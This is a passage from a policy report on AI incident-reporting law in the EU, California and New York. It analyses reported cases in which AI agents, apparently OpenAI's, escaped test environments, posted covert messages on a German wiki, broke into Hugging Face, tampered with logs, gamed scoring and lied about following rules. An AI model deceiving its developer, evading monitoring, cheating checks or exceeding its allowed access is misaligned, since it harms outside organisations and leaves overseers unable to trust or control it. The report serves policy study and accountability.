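- critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible;
- somebody breaches EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious damage.

This is close to the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, although the EU's list has no counterpart to the OECD's "harm to communities". Both definitions require harm that has already happened.

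The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission interprets this definition. "Unexpected system behaviour" is one of its examples of an incident or malfunction, so an agent that ignores its instructions easily meets the first half of the definition, but the second half is much harder to meet. A disruption is irreversible if, for instance, it requires rebuilding physical infrastructure or a hospital can't restore lost patient records. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Infringements of fundamental rights count only when they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, as when recruitment software excludes candidates because of their ethnicity.

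The invented case of the patient who reacted to penicillin would meet this test if the reaction put the patient in hospital. The command that nearly cut off a town's electricity would not meet it, because the engineer cancelled the command. The case of the agent that switched off its own logging would not meet it either.

This guidance covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models. The same definition applies to both, so the guidance is still the best clue to how the Commission might interpret that definition for a frontier model. But developers of general-purpose models have no official guidance of their own on the threshold, and Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

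### Two duties with different start dates

Article 55(1)(c) covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations falls into this category. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days.

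Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for credit scoring or recruitment. They must normally report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened within 15 days of learning of it, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several member states. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

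The provider must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft guidance lists disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files among the changes that could have this effect. The rule is sensible for failures involving agents, because the quickest repair may destroy the only record of what the agent did.

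Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed many of the high-risk rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not change.

But the delayed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, Article 73 covers almost no systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as employment. AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules follows in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious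 Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) concludes that the duty for general-purpose models already applies, while the one for high-risk systems does not yet.

### What a developer has to report, and when

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the details for frontier developers. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts who chaired the drafting, wrote its chapter on safety and security. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, though following it is not conclusive proof. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duty and must show in another way that it has met it.

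Under Commitment 9, the deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| Outcome | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

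The first report gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also covers what the company has done or intends to do, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company can leave two harder items for later. One is a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. The other is any pattern the company has noticed in its monitoring that seems connected to the incident.

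While the incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, which means fixing the harm where possible and dealing with the underlying risk. It must keep the records for at least five years. Suppose a company learns on 1 March that its model has attacked another firm's servers. The first report is due by 6 March and an update by 3 April. If the company resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June.

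This timetable largely addresses the Frontier Model Forum's concern about short deadlines, but it starts only when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. A company that monitors its models poorly therefore gets more time, at least under this deadline. Anthropic took about two months to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Whether or not the tip had to be reported, a failure can stay outside the timetable for that long. The Code does require companies to look for incidents, including in police reports, news coverage, social media and incident databases. The OECD's monitor could alert a developer to a failure of its own model, although the company's report would go to the AI Office, not the OECD.

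The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches raises a more technical problem, because such breaches are not among the four outcomes in Article 3(49). Frontier models had already caused serious breaches by the summer of 2026. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority wherever the two conflict, so a company could argue that it must report a break-in only if the break-in also caused one of the four harms. The counter-argument is that a deadline for breaches would have little purpose if companies could ignore most of them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

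Companies have some reason to report doubtful cases anyway. Signatories recognise in the Code that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's data protection rules, under which telling a regulator about a data breach does not automatically bring a penalty, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Reporting Template* (2025) lets a provider explain in its final report why the incident turned out not to be reportable. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the law may not have required a report OpenAI filed in 2026.

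### Near misses

The AI Act does not mention near misses. In the Code, a near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but ultimately did not. Signatories must take such events into account at three points:

- when they list the risks their models could pose;
- when they decide whether their overall safety framework is still adequate;
- when they decide whether to update the Model Report, the document that explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable.

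None of these requires an incident report. A company whose agent nearly disabled a power station could conclude that its safeguards had worked and tell nobody outside the company.

Some information about near misses may still reach the AI Office. If a near miss seriously weakens the company's case that a model is safe, the company must update the Model Report and give the Office access within five business days of confirming the update. The company itself judges whether its case still holds. It can also include data on near misses in a report on a later serious incident that seems connected to them, but the Office then learns of them only after someone has suffered harm.

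*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and describes this as consistent with the safety literature in other fields. The case for compulsory reporting of near misses is strong for frontier models, because a report could warn another developer before the same behaviour causes harm. But a company that runs millions of agent tasks may see so many blocked commands that full reports on all of them would bury the important ones. Short notices about attempts to disable human controls would be a reasonable place to start.

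### The Commission's powers

Providers had a year to adapt before the Commission could enforce their duties. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model and order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

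Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the compliance site risktemplate (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The same ceiling applies to a provider that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information.

The Commission has so far used the mildest of these powers, the request for information. On 29 August Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent such requests to leading model providers. More than 30 companies received them, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

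The Commission's later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were more specific. According to press coverage summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Asking for the number of incidents suggests that the reporting duty had not given the Commission a full count, either because companies had not reported everything they should or because many of the incidents fell below the reporting threshold.

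Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers. It calls on EU leaders to go beyond asking questions and use evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. This is a particular weakness for incident reporting, because the AI Office can punish a company for hiding an incident only if someone else reports it or the Office's investigators find it.

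### California's SB 53

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, better known for handling earthquakes and wildfires. The law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or injury;
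- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring.

The last of these, deception, counts even if it harms no one, but only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A California Assembly committee analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

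A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that whistleblower protections cover breaches of these duties, so staff who disclose an unreported incident have some protection. Large developers that fail to report face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the EU's maximum and even smaller compared with a frontier company's revenue.

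The report is short. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It does not require a root cause analysis or regular updates, so the Office of Emergency Services could learn quickly that something had happened without learning why. The requirement to disclose internal use is valuable, though, because it shows that the legislature expected some incidents to occur before a product existed.

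Large developers must also send the Office, normally every three months, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the California Legislature. A safety researcher outside the company could therefore report a suspected incident without waiting for the developer, although outsiders will rarely see deception inside a laboratory.

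### New York, Illinois and Washington

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred to report it to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

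The amendments brought the law close to California's. In the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, safety incidents included cases where a model autonomously did something other than what a user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This would have covered open disobedience as well as deception. It might have covered the agent that switched off its own logging, which made no attempt to hide what it had done. Under California's wording, a company could say that an agent that acts openly has not used deceptive techniques.

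The Huxiu article describes an Illinois law on AI safety measures that explicitly covers the development of models as well as their release. The law's main disclosure duties still apply to deployment, so it influences internal testing mostly through risk assessments and yearly outside audits.

Congress could replace these state laws with a single federal rule, but there is no sign that it has. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and no court appears to have struck down the reporting duties in California or New York. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta wrote that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after AI breakouts.

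Earlier bills in Congress covered only voluntary reporting. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, from Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, would have created a public database for voluntary reports of AI security and safety incidents. A House bill of the same year, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have directed NIST to add AI weaknesses to the national database of software vulnerabilities and to consider whether voluntary incident reporting was needed. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended.

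The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further by requiring developers to submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The bill mainly concerns evaluating models before release, although the programme would also collect data on the likelihood of events such as loss of control. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse too, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where, as Uuk notes, Democrats have won both chambers.

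SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's reporting rules, and developers can then follow it instead. The disclosure process that the White House ordered in October 2026 might eventually qualify. If it did, companies would write one report instead of several, but California would no longer receive incident reports unless federal officials shared them.

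### One deception under each law

Suppose a company tests an unreleased frontier model by asking it to look for security flaws in software. A monitoring program records every command. The model runs a command that the rules of the test forbid, deletes it from the record, and tells an engineer that it followed the rules. Another engineer notices the gap the next day. The command does no damage and affects nobody outside the company.

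Article 55 may not apply to the company in this example, and even if it does, it would not require a report, because none of the four outcomes in Article 3(49) occurred. The Huxiu article argues that the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, which would leave out the stage at which the summer's failures took place. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that a model can fall under the Act even if the company never releases it. The Act's recitals give that view some support, since they exempt purely internal use only when it is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights.

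A company that has signed the Code would have to decide whether the deception was a near miss. The Code's glossary defines deception to include behaviour that undermines oversight, which describes deleting the record well. It counts as a near miss if the company decides that a serious incident could have followed. The company has published no Model Report for the unreleased model, but a near miss involving a "similar model" can also be grounds for updating a report. If the company already sells an earlier version with much the same tendencies, the AI Office might learn of the deception through an update to that version's report.

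California could require a report within 15 days because the model deceived its developer and interfered with monitoring during a test meant to find security flaws, not to provoke dishonesty. The company would still have to decide whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hiding forbidden commands during security work may well meet that standard, but a company could argue that one deleted line is weak evidence of such a risk.

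If the engineers had deliberately left the record unprotected to see whether the model would tamper with it, California would not require a report. This exception keeps companies from being punished for testing their models for deception. It also excludes some of the best evidence, because a company may first discover deception in a test designed to reveal it.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Report on the harmless deception? | First deadline for a reportable incident |
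|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | In force | No | Without undue delay |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Little practical effect before December 2027 | No | 2 to 15 days |
| Code of Practice | In use by signatories | No incident report; internal review if it was a near miss | 2 to 15 days |
| SB 53 | In force | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
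| RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Not yet; then probably as in California | 72 hours |

The same company could therefore have to report an event to California that the EU's much larger regulator could not require it to report as an incident. The EU's rules would be more demanding if someone had died in a conventional accident involving a high-risk system.

### Where the reports go next

None of these laws provides for sending incident reports to the OECD, even with the names removed. The Commission aims to align its high-risk guidance with the OECD's framework, but only in definitions and formats.

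National authorities in the EU must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident reported under Article 73, whether or not they have acted on it. According to Uuk, the AI Office also presented an overview of technological developments, including incidents, to the AI Act's Advisory Forum in November.

Article 78 of the Act protects the confidentiality of what companies submit. It allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where agreements guarantee adequate protection. Virkkunen has raised AI incidents in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, warning that they often cross borders and are likely to recur.

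The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that California can share a critical safety incident report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list doesn't include foreign governments, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. If a model also runs in Europe, the federal government could receive a report about it that EU authorities never see, unless the developer sends it to them too.

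The public will see only the Office of Emergency Services' anonymised yearly summaries, which begin in 2027, according to another law firm, Fisher Phillips. So few companies train models above California's threshold that a detailed account of any one incident might identify the developer. The Office may have to choose between protecting the companies and publishing enough detail for other developers to learn from.

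## OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began leaving messages on DSEwiki, a German-language website for programmers. The agents could read web pages for their tasks but had no permission to write on them. Within weeks they had left about 18,000 messages. Nobody was hurt, so the case shows how reporting systems built mainly around harm handle a failure that causes very little harm.

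### From the first messages to the Commission

DSEwiki, which anyone can edit, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents used it to swap answers to test questions, such as the median salary of cashiers in 2014, and to share ideas for getting around OpenAI's limits. They also discussed impersonating the site's moderators.

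*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 names that the agents gave themselves over six weeks. According to other accounts, the activity lasted two months. An agent can use more than one name, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents there were. Press estimates range from several hundred to thousands.

OpenAI seems to have noticed the messages on the wiki by June. Euractiv's *Quand les agents d'OpenAI prennent le contrôle de votre site web* reports that internet addresses linked to the company visited the wiki in June and July, apparently to follow its agents. These visits suggest that OpenAI found the messages late and then kept quiet about them, whereas The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* presents the case as one that the company's monitoring missed.

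Four independent researchers working with a group called the Nightingale Collective found the messages while searching the web for traces of agents. On 27 August they contacted the wiki's administrator, Helmut Leitner, a freelance software developer in Graz, Austria. He had not known about the messages, and he gave the researchers his log files and permission to investigate. OpenAI does not appear to have contacted him.

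The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't fully answer an allegation about executives.

OpenAI confirmed the "wiki incident" on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, similar to others it had disclosed. It did not say when it had learned of the incident. On 7 September, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission had received an incident report and was "looking into it", according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026).

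### Did OpenAI owe the EU a report?

The AI Act requires reporting of serious incidents, which Article 3(49) defines by four kinds of harm. The first is death or serious harm to health, which did not occur. The second is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a programmers' wiki with two edits a year is not critical infrastructure.

The third is a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Hennis knows of no published account that identifies one. The agents may have tried to impersonate the site's administrators, which could have wronged Leitner, but under the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems, the interference should be significant and on a large scale.

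Serious damage to property or the environment is the closest fit. The agents' messages swamped the site for several weeks, and one test in the guidance is whether an owner can still use the property for its intended purpose. But Leitner told Euractiv that wikis should be built to withstand such interference without damage. He compared it to an attack by internet trolls and said he saw it as more of an opportunity than a disaster. A regulator would find it hard to insist that the site suffered serious damage if its owner doesn't think it did.

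The event therefore probably falls below the threshold. The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches in the EU's Code of Practice doesn't clearly apply either, because posting on a page that anyone can edit isn't a break-in, even if the agents had to get past OpenAI's restrictions to do it. The case could count as a near miss under the Code if it could have led to a serious incident, but the Code doesn't require incident reports for near misses.

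Whether the Act covers models during testing is also disputed. As The Next Web notes, Article 55's duties apply once a model is on the market, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said whether the wiki agents ran on a released model. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that an exemption for testing before release probably puts another OpenAI case, the break-in at Hugging Face, outside the reporting rules. The same argument could apply to the wiki case.

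The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, an unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower account, in which the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase but can act if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The wiki is an Austrian's website and so is in the EU, but it is free and nearly unused, so it is unclear whether flooding it affects a market.

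### Why file anyway

OpenAI has not explained why it filed. Hennis suggests that the Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing made filing easier. OpenAI had also just said publicly that it needed to disclose more, and a narrow reading of the law would have been hard to reconcile with that statement. The possible penalties also favored filing, since a wrong decision not to report could lead to a heavy fine, while a report takes some staff time and causes some embarrassment.

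As Soares notes, these reasons don't explain why OpenAI filed no report on RubyGems, a service for distributing software packages that OpenAI's models reached in May after leaving a test environment. The publicity around the wiki may explain the difference, but this is impossible to judge without knowing when OpenAI filed its report on the wiki.

The Commission has not published OpenAI's report, the date OpenAI filed it, or the provision it was filed under. The date matters most because Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay". If OpenAI filed in June or July, EU officials knew about the agents well before the public did, and the confidential channel worked. If it filed after 4 September, the Commission may have learned of the case from the press. On the day of the Reuters story, the Commission told Euractiv that it was in close contact with OpenAI about the incident, which is consistent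 with either possibility.

Regnier said the Commission expects a company's report to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures it plans to take, according to The Next Web. For the wiki, those measures would presumably include better limits on what agents can write to the web and a faster way of noticing when they write to it. Hennis points out that the Code already lists public forums among the places where a company may watch for unexpected use of its models.

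No decision on the wiki appears to have been published since September. The AI Office has questioned OpenAI, but apparently about other things. Its first information requests went out before the wiki became public, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The later requests described in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concern agents that hacked outside organisations, in OpenAI's case Hugging Face.

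In early October, Executive Vice-President Virkkunen met the EU's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, to discuss why AI incidents were increasing. According to Bot Mutiny, the experts warned that many incidents may go unreported because leading laboratories have inadequate security and safety practices.

### What the other channels knew

The OECD's incident monitor added the wiki to its database under the date of 4 September, the day of the Reuters story. It had no earlier warning because it depends on the news. It also created more than one entry:

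- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), dated 4 September, gives the start of the events as May 2023.
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), with the same date, places them in spring 2024.
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), dated 6 September, combines the wiki with the attack on Hugging Face.

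All three entries are labelled "AI incident", which is defensible because the OECD's definition includes harm to communities and doesn't require the harm to be serious. But the model-written explanation in the third entry calls the wiki "critical online infrastructure", which would exaggerate the event's seriousness to anyone comparing it with a power cut. An analyst who relied on the database would count the wiki incident up to three times, and two of the entries have the wrong year. The entries contain no information about the agents' instructions or the model they ran on.

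Leitner had better evidence than the monitor, but he told Euractiv that he had not contacted any EU regulator because he didn't know which one was responsible. The OECD intended its common reporting form for people in his position as well as for companies, but had not opened a way to submit it.

The G7's reporting channel could not have revealed the incident. OpenAI's first Hiroshima report dates from April 2025, more than a year before the agents reached the wiki. The company has since filed another, but the questionnaire doesn't ask about particular incidents.

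No public record has emerged of OpenAI telling the UK AISI or its American counterpart, CAISI, about the wiki, though it could have briefed either institute in confidence. OpenAI said on 5 September that it was working with dozens of government regulatory agencies around the world, according to The Next Web, but it did not name them or say what it had told them.

Likewise, no report to California's Office of Emergency Services is public, but state law keeps such reports confidential. OpenAI at least had a procedure. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has a section on "critical safety incidents", the California law's term, that includes a part on external reporting.

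OpenAI probably didn't have to use that procedure for the wiki. Agents that pool test answers without their developer's knowledge arguably deceive it, but California's rule on deception also requires showing that they materially increased catastrophic risk, which would be much harder. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events".

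In August, several members of Congress wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident and asked, among other things, how often its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to a follow-up letter from Representative Casar (2026), OpenAI's reply of 31 August mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but did not describe or count them. It is unclear whether the footnote refers to the wiki. Casar also complained that the reply named no government agency with which OpenAI had shared information about the Hugging Face incident.

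Casar sent that letter two days before the Reuters story. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents were using outside websites, why it had not disclosed this, and how it could have missed nearly 20,000 messages. He wanted answers by 24 September. Nolan reported that Representative Pat Ryan had already promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November.

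By then, researchers had found several more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had posted messages and shared data, Fortune (2026) reported. Volunteers later traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, much of the evidence has no independent confirmation, and the volunteers usually can't tell which company was running the agents. A developer could check its own logs, but OpenAI had so far acknowledged only the activity on DSEwiki.

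### OpenAI's own rules for disclosure

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, as it had promised after the wiki story. It covers unintended behaviour found in training, evaluation or deployment, a much broader category than the harms in Article 3(49). That category would include the hypothetical agent that switched off its own logging. OpenAI says it will favour disclosure even when it isn't sure an incident is significant.

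Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how the process works. Any employee can flag a suspected case. The company's safety and alignment teams review it and choose one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

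OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating. It may also hold back details for security or legal reasons, or to give others time to fix a weakness. Employees who think the reviewers were wrong to reject a case can take it to senior leadership.

OpenAI published six reports with the framework. Judging by press accounts, each report describes what the models did, and some also include which model was involved and how often the behaviour occurred. The table summarises the six reports, based on Fried and Sabin's account.

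| Models | What they did | Outside services used |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model related to GPT-6 Astra | Wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages; OpenAI found 27 such summaries | None mentioned |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in training | Aimed to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source | None mentioned |
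| A model looking for company earnings | Searched for other people's exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, then made up the figures | A code-sharing site and email services |
| Models on two occasions, in October and January | Uploaded data and an image from a task to public websites without asking the user | File-hosting sites |
| Models in separate training runs | Used an internal software store as a message board to exchange requests and answers | None mentioned |
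| Agents working together | Uploaded a workbook so that other agents could retrieve it, against instructions to use only local files | File-hosting sites |

None of these cases obviously meets the EU threshold for a serious incident, so the public would probably not have heard of them through any legal channel. Reports of them are still useful to other developers. The message board inside OpenAI's software store resembles the one on DSEwiki, which suggests agents found ways to communicate in more than one setting. A company that gives its agents shared storage could look for the same behaviour there.

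The reports also show how late disclosure was. OpenAI said that all six incidents took place in the previous six months (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*), but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, about eleven months before publication. If they are right, meeting even the slower of the two fixed targets would have meant disclosing that case many months sooner.

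### Who decides what counts

The main objection to the framework is that OpenAI alone decides which cases qualify. Its staff flag the cases, choose the track and judge whether a legal concern justifies a delay. If they reject a case, nobody outside the company will know it existed. The right of appeal is a safeguard against a careless reviewer, but appeals go to senior leadership, who, according to Reuters, knew about the wiki for weeks and said nothing.

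Johnston told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that expanding the existing laws would be a more durable solution. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company acted voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI doesn't present its framework as final and wants to work out more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

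The framework is still a clear improvement on what OpenAI had before. Unlike the Hiroshima Code, it sets deadlines, and because these are published, outsiders can hold the company to them, at least in cases they know about. Outsiders could judge the framework much better if OpenAI also published how many cases its employees flagged, how many the reviewers rejected and how long each decision took, which would reveal no technical secrets.

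The framework's weakest point is that its track for larger investigations has no fixed deadline. The wiki case would probably have gone on that track because it involved Leitner's website. OpenAI could therefore have followed its new rules and still published nothing by the time the researchers wrote to Leitner on 27 August.

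## Models that broke into real systems during security tests

Before releasing a frontier model, developers test how well it can hack. A common test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find secret data hidden on a practice network. Testers switch off the safeguards that customers would encounter to measure the model's full ability. In the first seven months of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond the practice networks during such tests and attacked real people and organisations. Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases.

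Unlike the agents on DSEwiki, some of these models got into other people's servers and data. Outsiders still had little chance of hearing about it, because a test has no customers to complain and a company that finds an intruder on its servers can't easily tell whose AI model it is. The table shows how each failure became known. A dash marks a detail that remains unclear.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | Who heard first | When the public learned | Who investigated |
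|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | 8–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 19 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Both companies, CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research |
| Three Anthropic cases | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | The company that built the tests and the organisations affected, 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic and the test builder; METR by agreement |
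| Fourth Anthropic case | January | Anthropic, August | – | 9 September | Anthropic; METR by agreement |
| UK AISI's test | 25–28 July | UK AISI, 28 July | GitHub and others affected, order unclear | 4 August | UK AISI, Anthropic; METR to review |
| Meta | – | – | – | August | – |
| Google | – | – | – | September | – |

### The warnings before Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, worked out the next day that its models were probably responsible, and told Hugging Face. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said publicly that the models had searched for the answers to a hacking test and had inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

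Going from first suspicion to public disclosure in two days is fast. But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company could have acted much earlier. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a makeshift message board and reaching the internet without permission.
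- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and decided that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. They took the store offline.
- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed. The next day, agents found another way out.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It says the leaders in charge of incident response did not realize at the time how significant the agents' messages to one another were.

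The company did make one prompt report in this period. On 6 July, the day after finding the compromised software store, it told the store's developer, JFrog, about the flaw that the agents had exploited. Software companies have had routines for reporting such flaws for decades, so OpenAI's staff knew what to do. There was no similar routine for reporting that agents had seized control of a system without permission. The events of 5 July would fit well within the definition of a control incident that NIST and the two US security agencies published in October, although nobody outside OpenAI had yet been harmed.

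*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account within three days of OpenAI's first statement. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. It also clarified that the "pre-release model" in its first statement was an internal research prototype. A regulator deciding whether the AI Act applied would have wanted to know from the start that OpenAI had never meant to release it.

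OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents behaved, but only between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three researchers spent a total of six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board that week. The agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

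The start date excluded all the warnings from May to 5 July, so the investigators could explain what the agents did during the attack, but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them sooner. Redaction was less of a problem because, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

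METR has since asked for much more access for such investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can establish basic facts more quickly. Its work at OpenAI seems to fit that description, provided that somebody carries out the wider investigation afterwards.

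### How Anthropic found its own cases

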